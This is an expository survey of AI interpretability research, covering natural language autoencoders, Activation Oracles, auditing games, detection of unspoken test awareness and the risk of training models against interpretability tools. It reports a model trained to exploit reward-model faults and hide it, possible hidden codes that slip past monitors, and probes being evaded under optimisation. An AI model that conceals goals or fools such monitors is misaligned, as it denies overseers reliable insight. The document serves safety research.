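Training begins with a warm start, because a verbalizer that is just a copy of the target has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features of each text a language model would use to predict what comes next. The answers are essentially summaries of the text. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is usually about 0.3 to 0.4.

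After the warm start, the reconstructor can learn directly from its errors, but the verbalizer can't, because it chooses whole words, which can't be adjusted slightly to reduce an error. The verbalizer therefore learns through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), and two descriptions lead to the reconstructions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their squared errors are 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4 and 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, so the first description becomes more likely. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the style it learned in the warm start.

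By the end of training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The loss does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

### Whether the text depends on the target

The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might work out the input text from the activation and write a plausible commentary on it. We can test for this by changing the target's weights while keeping the text the same. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with copies of four models, each copy trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers were trained only on the original models. For any one model, the same text produced three different answers from three copies with different secrets, which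 couldn't happen if the verbalizer were only commenting on the text.

The descriptions could also reflect Claude's summaries from the warm start. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post from the MATS research training programme, reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which every summary ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all descriptions in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. When Claude instead wove a love of Carthage into the summaries, the share of descriptions mentioning it fell to 9% within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help rebuild the activation waste space. This is reassuring about biases that are the same for every text, but not about falsehoods that vary with the text.

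### False descriptions that score well

In the same post's third experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were related to each text but false. The researchers trained one NLA on these and another on normal summaries, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the claims in their descriptions against the text:

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
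| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Training also made the normal NLA less truthful. One possible reason is that descriptions end with a passage about the text's last token, which Claude quoted correctly even when told to make everything else up. An NLA trained on that final passage alone reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may therefore account for most of the score, so the rest of the description can be wrong without lowering it much.

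Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 does much better. The post gives its accuracy as 64% for claims about themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details, with an FVE of only 0.61. For example, the description for a text on Korean historical records named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They advise users to read for themes and to trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims are more often true.

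They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this suggests the score rewards closeness rather than truth. It gives the hypothetical example of a reconstructor that recovers only the idea of Texas from "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". Both phrases would score the same, but only the first helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin.

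### Editing the description to change the behaviour

People can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but checking a claim about the model's reasoning takes a causal test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break, before the model began the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

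The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were partly incoherent. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. Replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

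A second experiment avoids the objection that adding anything related to mice makes a model more likely to write "mouse". The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model with the difference, which made odd answers more common than a random push did. The edit didn't name the answer it produced, so it must have changed something earlier in the process. But the effect is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adds that the edited state might represent the instructions rather than a belief about them.

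### Descriptions rarely give causes

An explanation of why a model did something should help people predict what would have changed its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on thousands of unexpected behaviours that an automated search found, mostly in responses to real users' prompts. In one, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function's output in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

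An AI agent then had to predict from a transcript whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an NLA, an Activation Oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone, for either target model or any of the three families of predictor. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* also finds that NLA descriptions can mention an influence without reporting whether it changed the outcome.

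In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on a narrower question, whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their NLAs for Qwen3-8B stopped improving at this after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changing the design didn't help. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a better verbalizer won't solve the problem, and people will have to run experiments to find causes.

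### Hidden codes, and whether people can read the text

Since the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code that carries the useful information in the word order, for example, rather than in the meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

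Two other changes, removing contradictions and summarising each description in two or three sentences, did much more damage. Both discard information, so we would expect some loss even without a code. But these tests can't rule out a code in the choice of false claims. If the verbalizer always invented a Portuguese fishing village for one kind of text and a Japanese pottery for another, the reconstructor could learn the pattern, and the pattern would survive translation into French. The post about Qwen2.5-7B suggests something like this as one explanation for its false claims that scored well.

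Another shortcut is to copy the input. Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that reads 12 neighbouring activations, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, so a description can score fairly well by copying the text, even though this gives the reader no new information.

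The descriptions remain readable, though their writing quality declines steadily during training. A larger problem is that readers can't tell which parts of a fluent description are true. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. Applying both throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event, the ordinary NLA wrongly named the universities as Berkeley and Loyola, while the new one mentioned only a "likely university setting". Applying both for just the last 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers inserted into the activations.

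### What the descriptions leave out

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means that the reconstruction misses 20–40% of the variation in the activations. Each standard NLA also reads only one layer. Bazzani and Mossing's NLA was trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but it named each of six secret words more reliably from an earlier layer. A version that reads 28 layers at once did better on these words.

A higher FVE also doesn't always mean a more useful description. As training went on, the NLAs became worse at showing how Qwen had solved a maths problem and when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Details that help an auditor may contribute little to reconstructing an activation, so training can replace them with details that improve reconstruction more.

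Some of a model's internal content may be impossible to put into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other tools can detect it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) examines which internal content a model can report. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic.

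The Jacobian lens measures how an activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that this identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize". Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place this reportable content in a band of intermediate layers, so the choice of layer for an NLA could matter a great deal. The content plays a causal role in reasoning but is smaller in magnitude than the rest of the activation. A loss based on squared distance gives little weight to small signals, so training may give an NLA little incentive to describe some of the content that matters most. However, an NLA isn't limited in principle to what the target model would say itself, because its verbalizer trains on whole activations.

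### Tracing a fault to its source

The best evidence that NLAs are useful comes from a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the reply was in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian reply.

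The researchers found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" first language, perhaps from training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. This confirmation doesn't depend on the NLA, but they didn't test whether a simpler method would have helped them find the examples as quickly.

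### Auditing with and without training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with other tools in a version of the 2025 auditing game. The target, a variant of Haiku 3.5, was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 faulty preferences of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. It was then trained to exploit 47 of these preferences, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent won the game if it discovered that the target knew its habits exploited these faulty preferences.

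The original charts give the success rate for every set of tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, gives figures only for agents without training data:

| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3%, even with other interpretability tools | 12–15% |
| Initial training text only | Search alone works well | No benefit |
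| All training data | Worse than with the initial text only | Better than without an NLA |

Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the agents, whichever set of tools the agents had. They revealed single habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not the idea of reward-model faults that connected them. Agents with all the training data did worse than agents with only the initial text. The documents about the study were in the initial text, but the agents with all the data mostly searched the later training data.

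The NLA's advantage without training data is large, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also knew from earlier work that a layer just before the middle of the model had a relevant feature, so they used that layer. NLAs for a later layer didn't mention reward models at all. The researchers had revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which suits a tool like this. And since the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, it had also been trained on the invented study. It could therefore mention the study because of its own training instead of the activation. An auditor would still want to know about the study, but the mention would be weaker evidence of what the target was computing at that moment.

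*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why the method succeeded here but failed to predict the effects of prompt edits. A tool that reads activations can beat one that reads the transcript only if the activations contain something the transcript doesn't, such as a secret learned in training. The audited model had such a secret, but in the prompt-edit experiment the causes were usually visible in the prompt.

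How much an NLA adds also depends on the reader's ability. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, a book's historical period or a writer's native language. Qwen was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at working from the text alone, so an NLA would add less for such a reader.

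### Measuring unspoken awareness of tests

NLAs may be able to show that a model recognises a safety test without saying so. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this across many tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They used a language model to label whether each description referred to a test, and counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description was labelled positive. Two researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the labels 97% of the time.

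The control was 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of Claude for coding. The method flagged two of them (4%), both conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. According to Anthropic, the method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. With only 50 control transcripts, the true control rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation rate of 26% is therefore clearly different from the control rate, but a rate of 6% isn't.

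Nobody can observe what the model concluded, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Steering the model towards awareness of tests raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. They also made prompts from 11 evaluations more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The rate fell or stayed the same every time, though some of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

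These results support using the measure to compare one evaluation with another, but not to estimate how often the model thinks it is being tested. The rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose each description independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting as aware. A transcript with 50 descriptions then has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% chance of counting as aware, and one with 200 has an 18% chance, although the model is the same. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model mentioned being tested, because the 50 sampled tokens rarely included the short passage where it did so. Even descriptions of tokens next to that passage showed no awareness.

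*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises the more basic doubt that the measure might track how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark. Both would change in the same way under steering and rewriting. Testing the measure on real users who paste in exam questions could help separate the possibilities. If the rate is high for them too, the measure may be responding to the format. The experiment by Donnelly and colleagues is another reason for caution, because none of their tools reliably detected when a model had recognised a test.

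Researchers could also ask the model whether a transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because a question may lead the model to draw conclusions it hadn't drawn at the time, and a deceptive model could lie. They acknowledge that a simple probe might also avoid both problems.

### Activation Oracles, which answer questions

An Activation Oracle lets the user choose what to ask about an activation. Researchers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. For example, they tell an assistant to discuss paradoxes in quantum mechanics, record an activation from later in the conversation, and ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user. They know the correct answer from the instruction they gave the assistant.

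This is convenient when an investigator knows what to ask, but a question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether the model represents a user as Russian, an oracle can answer yes without using the activation. An NLA that mentions Russian unprompted provides stronger evidence, and nobody investigating the language fault would have known to ask about it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about making brand names memorable. In *current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle that read the tokens just before a model's answer predicted whether the answer would be A or B barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55).

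The skills overlap, since a verbalizer from an NLA makes a better starting point for an oracle than the plain model does. But training the model to reproduce the text that came before an activation takes less compute and often works just as well.

### Other models, and long transcripts

An NLA's output isn't limited to a list of concepts, so one NLA can help with many questions. However, each base model and layer needs its own trained NLA. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested four models from three families and found that an NLA also works on lightly retrained copies of its original model. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of the four.

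The compute it requires limits how widely people can use the method. Reinforcement learning on Gemma-3-27B took 16 high-end processors a day and a half to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts.

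Bazzani and Mossing tried to get by with fewer descriptions by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped when Qwen had invented a result after a tool failed, because signs of the invention appeared throughout the false passage, but it made the NLA worse at finding a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of the answer. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for therefore can't know how much text to average over.

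### The scorecard

These results make NLAs a good source of hypotheses, especially about what a model knows that doesn't appear in the transcript. They don't justify treating a description as confirmation of a hypothesis, or treating a description that mentions no problem as a sign that nothing is wrong.

| Requirement | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the trained model | Largely met | The same text gives different secret words for differently trained copies |
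| Faithfulness | Partly met | Edited descriptions can change behaviour, but many specific claims are false and few give causes |
| Completeness | Not met | Descriptions miss 20–40% of the variation in one layer, and all the other layers |
| Assurance | Not met | The method can miss even awareness that the model states openly |
| Legibility | Largely met | The text is readable and shows little sign of a hidden code, but readers can't tell which claims are true |
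| Usefulness beyond simpler methods | Depends on the task | NLAs helped agents find a hidden motive without training data, but not predict the effects of prompt edits |
| Generality | Partly met | One NLA serves many questions, but each base model needs its own and long transcripts are too expensive |
| Robustness to optimisation | Unknown | None of these tests trained a target model using an NLA's output |

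## Checking that the method survives training and stronger models

Researchers validate a method on particular models, which developers later replace with models that are larger, built differently, or trained using the method's own output. The method can stop working after any of these changes. When a model has been trained using the method's output, the results may look better than before even if the method no longer works.

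The first difficulty with larger models is the amount of work. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Labeling them all at one minute each, eight hours a day, would take one person about 170 years. Language models therefore already write most labels, and Cammarata's work on neurons relied on AI agents to run the experiments.

### How AI agents write and test labels

A one-shot label, written in the usual way from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, comes with no test on texts that could refute it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system called InterpAgent that adds such tests:

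1. The agent starts with a one-shot label.
2. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't.
3. It runs all 24 through the model under study and records how strongly the feature responds.
4. It scores the label on seven measures, such as how well the label predicts which texts activate the feature and how far apart the two groups of activations are.
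5. It revises the label to address the weakest scores, up to four times, then ranks all the labels by their average position on the seven measures.

One feature in a Gemma 2 model had the one-shot label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised labels all added that the texts were in informal French. For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" scored about equally well, so the agent reported that the feature was polysemantic.

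A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini was the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because each original label competed with up to four revised ones. With four revisions, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good. The agent also revised the labels to score well on the same measures used to rank them. A fairer test would compare only the final label with the original, using new prompts.

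Testing also takes many prompts. With five labels and 24 prompts per label, each feature needs 120 prompts, and a dictionary of 30 million features needs 3.6 billion. A team would probably test only the features it planned to rely on, which InterpAgent can help find. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, InterpAgent looks for features that are more active on Spanish prompts than on others and corrects for the number of features it has compared. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them.

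### Checking the interpreter

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the harder job of explaining what each part of a known circuit does. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could patch activations, see where attention heads took information from, and write new prompts to test its ideas. It averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds of experiments per part. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with those that human researchers had published for six circuits.

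The agent's explanations often matched the published ones. But explanations matched about as often when Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once, so the extra experiments did not consistently improve the match.

The measure itself was unreliable. One of the six was the GPT-2 small circuit for sentences about Mary and John, and Claude could list that circuit's heads and their roles from memory, though it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. To test how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed random numbers into the experimental results. Accuracy hardly changed until the random share passed 70%, then fell sharply. Claude was therefore using the evidence, though memory may have helped when the evidence was poor.

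The published explanations could also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly rejected the published description would have lost marks.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. An agent that sorts heads by function should group interchangeable heads together, and a score from −1 to 1 measures how well it does this. For the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. The test can detect a bad grouping but doesn't check whether the description of a group is right.

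Anyone who relies on an AI's explanations has to trust that AI as well as the method. This matters for the system Barez proposes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford (January 2026). The system would let a doctor ask a medical model why it advised against surgery, and then correct the model. An "investigator" model, similar to an Activation Oracle, would answer questions about the medical model's activations, and an agent would choose the tools and make the correction.

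Barez argues that users would know how far to trust the investigator, because it can reliably detect only the kinds of property included in its training. Knowing this limit is useful for planned questions, but a safety team also worries about flaws that nobody thought to include.

The agenda also includes plans to test rival guesses against each other. To find out whether part of the medical model detects age or risk factors in general, the system would compare a young patient who has many risk factors with an old patient who has few.

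The proposed correction is harder to check. Suppose the doctor learns that a patient's hair colour influenced the advice and asks the system to remove this influence. The system could adjust the medical model's weights so that the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour influenced the advice, then ask the investigator again on test cases. A "no" could mean that hair colour has stopped mattering, or only that the investigator no longer detects its influence. Changing the hair colour in patients' records and seeing whether the advice changes would distinguish the two.

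### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Labels use words that people already have, but a stronger model may use concepts that nobody has named. Chess is useful for studying this problem because AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. AlphaZero also isn't a language model, so researchers can use it to test whether they can find concepts as directions in a different kind of network. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already reported many familiar human concepts in AlphaZero's activations.

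Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar concepts. They chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something it had learned only recently. AlphaZero considers many continuations before it moves. For each position, they looked for a direction along which the activations scored higher in the continuation it chose than in those it rejected. For example, if the activations were (2, 1) in the chosen continuation and (1, 1) in a rejected one, the direction (1, 0) would give scores of 2 and 1. The real search compared the continuations move by move and favoured directions that used few of the layer's numbers.

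Most of the concepts were of no use for teaching. To filter them, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept and trained it on examples of that concept. They compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games could describe them as well as those in AlphaZero's games, which left fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

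Four grandmasters, who had all held world championship titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
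|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. (The study gives the last player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the shelter around Black's king, then moved it to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's idea "clever", and the grandmaster's score on that concept rose from 0 to 2 correct answers out of 4.

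Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, is statistically significant. The counts of gains and losses alone are weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

The study also had no control group of players. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaZero's solutions may have just encouraged the grandmasters to look for more unusual moves, though they think such experienced players would be less susceptible to this. The experiment with the early version of AlphaZero included training on random positions. Giving grandmasters a similar lesson would help show whether they learned the concepts or only looked for more unusual moves.

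*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a concept that one player apparently didn't learn. It involved valuing space and active pieces over captured material. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a later puzzle. The scores may also understate what people learned, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

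The results suggest that experts can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts from examples, without a written explanation. This is easier in chess than in most subjects because a strong program can supply the answers. If a model advised on public policy using an unfamiliar concept, its examples might be as hard to judge as its advice.

### Why selecting on a reading can spoil it

An interpretation tool can also become less accurate because developers act on its results. Suppose 10% of a company's candidate models have a serious flaw, and the tool catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 10 flawed models and 855 sound ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 1.2% chance (10/865) of being flawed.

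The 10 flawed models passed because the tool missed their flaws. If the company bases its next models on those that passed, or keeps the training methods that lead to the fewest warnings, it may favour flaws that the tool misses. Suppose that this cuts the tool's detection rate to 50%, while 10% of candidates are still flawed. Then 50 flawed models pass along with the 855 sound ones, and the chance that a passing model is flawed rises to 50/905, or about 5.5%.

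The company might not notice, because the pass rate has risen:

| Situation | Candidates that are flawed | Flawed models caught | Candidates that pass | Passing models that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 90% | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| The tool has become less accurate | 10% | 50% | 90.5% | 5.5% |
| The models have improved | 5.3% | 90% | 90.5% | 0.6% |

The last two situations have the same pass rate, but the risk is about nine times as high in the one where the tool has become less accurate. To tell them apart, the company needs models whose flaws it knows about without using the tool. It could plant flaws in models, develop those models in the usual way, and measure how many of the flaws the tool still catches.

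Models can be optimised to defeat an interpretation tool, and training on the tool's output applies this pressure at every step. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger therefore treats robustness to training as a separate level for a method to reach.

### Goodfire's intentional design

Some researchers want to use interpretability in training despite this danger. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) sets out a plan the company calls intentional design. Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. Goodfire wants them to see what each training example would teach the model and choose which parts it learns.

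The essay's example is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's maths, but it would also make the model always talk like a pirate. To separate these effects, Goodfire uses the gradient, which shows how small changes in the model's activations would affect its error on the text. It gives each item i in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary a score:

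$$s_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i\cdot g_t)$$

Here T is the number of tokens, f is the amount of the item at token t, d is the item's direction and g is the gradient at that token. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the amount of a pirate-speech item is 2 on the first and 0 on the second. If d·g is 0.3 on the first token, the score is (2 × 0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.3. Training on the text would most affect the items with large scores. In the essay's example, these include maths and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So".

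A developer could then keep the maths and discard the pirate speech. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because training on the same data still pushes the model towards pirate speech, and it learns to represent it another way. Goodfire says that methods which don't oppose the training process in this way have kept working in its experiments so far. It calls the pirate case a toy example that people could also handle by other means.

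The company's most detailed published test, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), used a different technique, probes, to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, first checked claims in Gemma's long answers, and the researchers trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma decided whether to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes graded the retractions and corrections, and these grades formed part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

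The main safeguard was to run the grading probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text from the model being trained, so training could change the text but not the network being probed. A separate reward for clear, relevant text made it harder to get a high grade with nonsense.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma model. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors without help. Another 13 came from fixing flagged claims, and 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The 58% also depended on generating 32 possible corrections and using the probes to select among them. With only the monitoring probes and inserted corrections, the original Gemma produced about 31% fewer hallucinations, so much of the benefit didn't require training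 on the probes.

The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it hadn't improved by making fewer of them. Its results on standard benchmarks were also similar. Developers would want to train on such tools because they are much cheaper. Running the probes over 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search as the grader.

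### Whether training on a tool destroys it

The usual objection is that any tool used for training stops being an independent check. Goodfire accepts that simply training a model against a probe can teach the model to fool the probe, but disputes that this must happen with every method. When Prasad and colleagues ran the grading probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy, the probes chose successful corrections just as well. Gemini's checks also found fewer false claims, so the improvement extended beyond the probes' own scores.

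This is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, but it covers only one model, one kind of behaviour and 360 training steps, and the comparison of the probes came from a single training run. The researchers used Gemini for both the training labels and the final evaluation, so some of its mistakes could have affected both, although they also checked many results by hand. They think learning the behaviour was easier for Gemma than evading the probes, but acknowledge that more training might change this. A hidden goal could be harder to remove than a habit of stating false facts, so evading the probes could be easier than giving up the goal. The experiment also didn't test Goodfire's broader plan to choose what a model learns from each example.

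Interpretation tools can become outdated even if nobody trains against them, because the meaning of a model's parts can drift during training. A label that was accurate at the start of training therefore needs testing again at the end. Goodfire lists this drift among the problems it still has to solve.

Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, so that the check stays independent. Faster tools such as sparse autoencoders could guide the training, while slower ones such as Activation Oracles and AI agents could examine the finished model. The company calls all such solutions hypothetical and says developers would need to test them extensively before using them on a frontier model. It also notes that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent information, which would limit their independence.

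In the company illustration, 5.5% of passing models were flawed after detection fell to 50%. A second tool that catches 90% of these flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would lower the figure to about 0.6%. If the second tool instead misses the same flaws as the first, the figure rises to 5.8%, because the second tool removes only sound models.

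## Specifying what a much stronger tool would provide

Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak wanted researchers to study "future strong versions" of interpretation methods as well as current ones. But "strong" is too vague to plan with. A tool that correctly explained any neuron someone pointed at would be strong, yet it might not help a company show that its model has no hidden plan. It is more useful to describe the future tool as a list of services, each with an input, an output and an error that its users most need to avoid:

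| Service | Input | Output | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | A model, a situation and a question | What the model represents about the answer | Reporting what people would believe instead |
| Show absence | A model and a definition of some computation | "Absent", or where it may be present | A false "absent" |
| Compare models | Two models | The differences that affect behaviour | A missed difference |
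| Find and change a goal | A model and a new goal | The present goal, and a model with the new one | A new goal that is slightly wrong |
| Extract knowledge | A model | Knowledge that people can use without running it | A false claim that nobody can check |
| Score reasoning in training | A model during training | A score for how it reasons | A score that rises while the reasoning stays bad |

### Eight levels of difficulty

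How hard a service is depends on the model and on what developers do with the result. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger divides the problem into eight levels, with higher numbers for those he expects to be harder:

| | Inspect the trained model | Explain how training produced it | Stay accurate when developers train on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some parts of a model | 1 | 2 | 3 |
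| A whole model that isn't deceptive | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| A whole model that may be deceptive | – | 7 | 8 |

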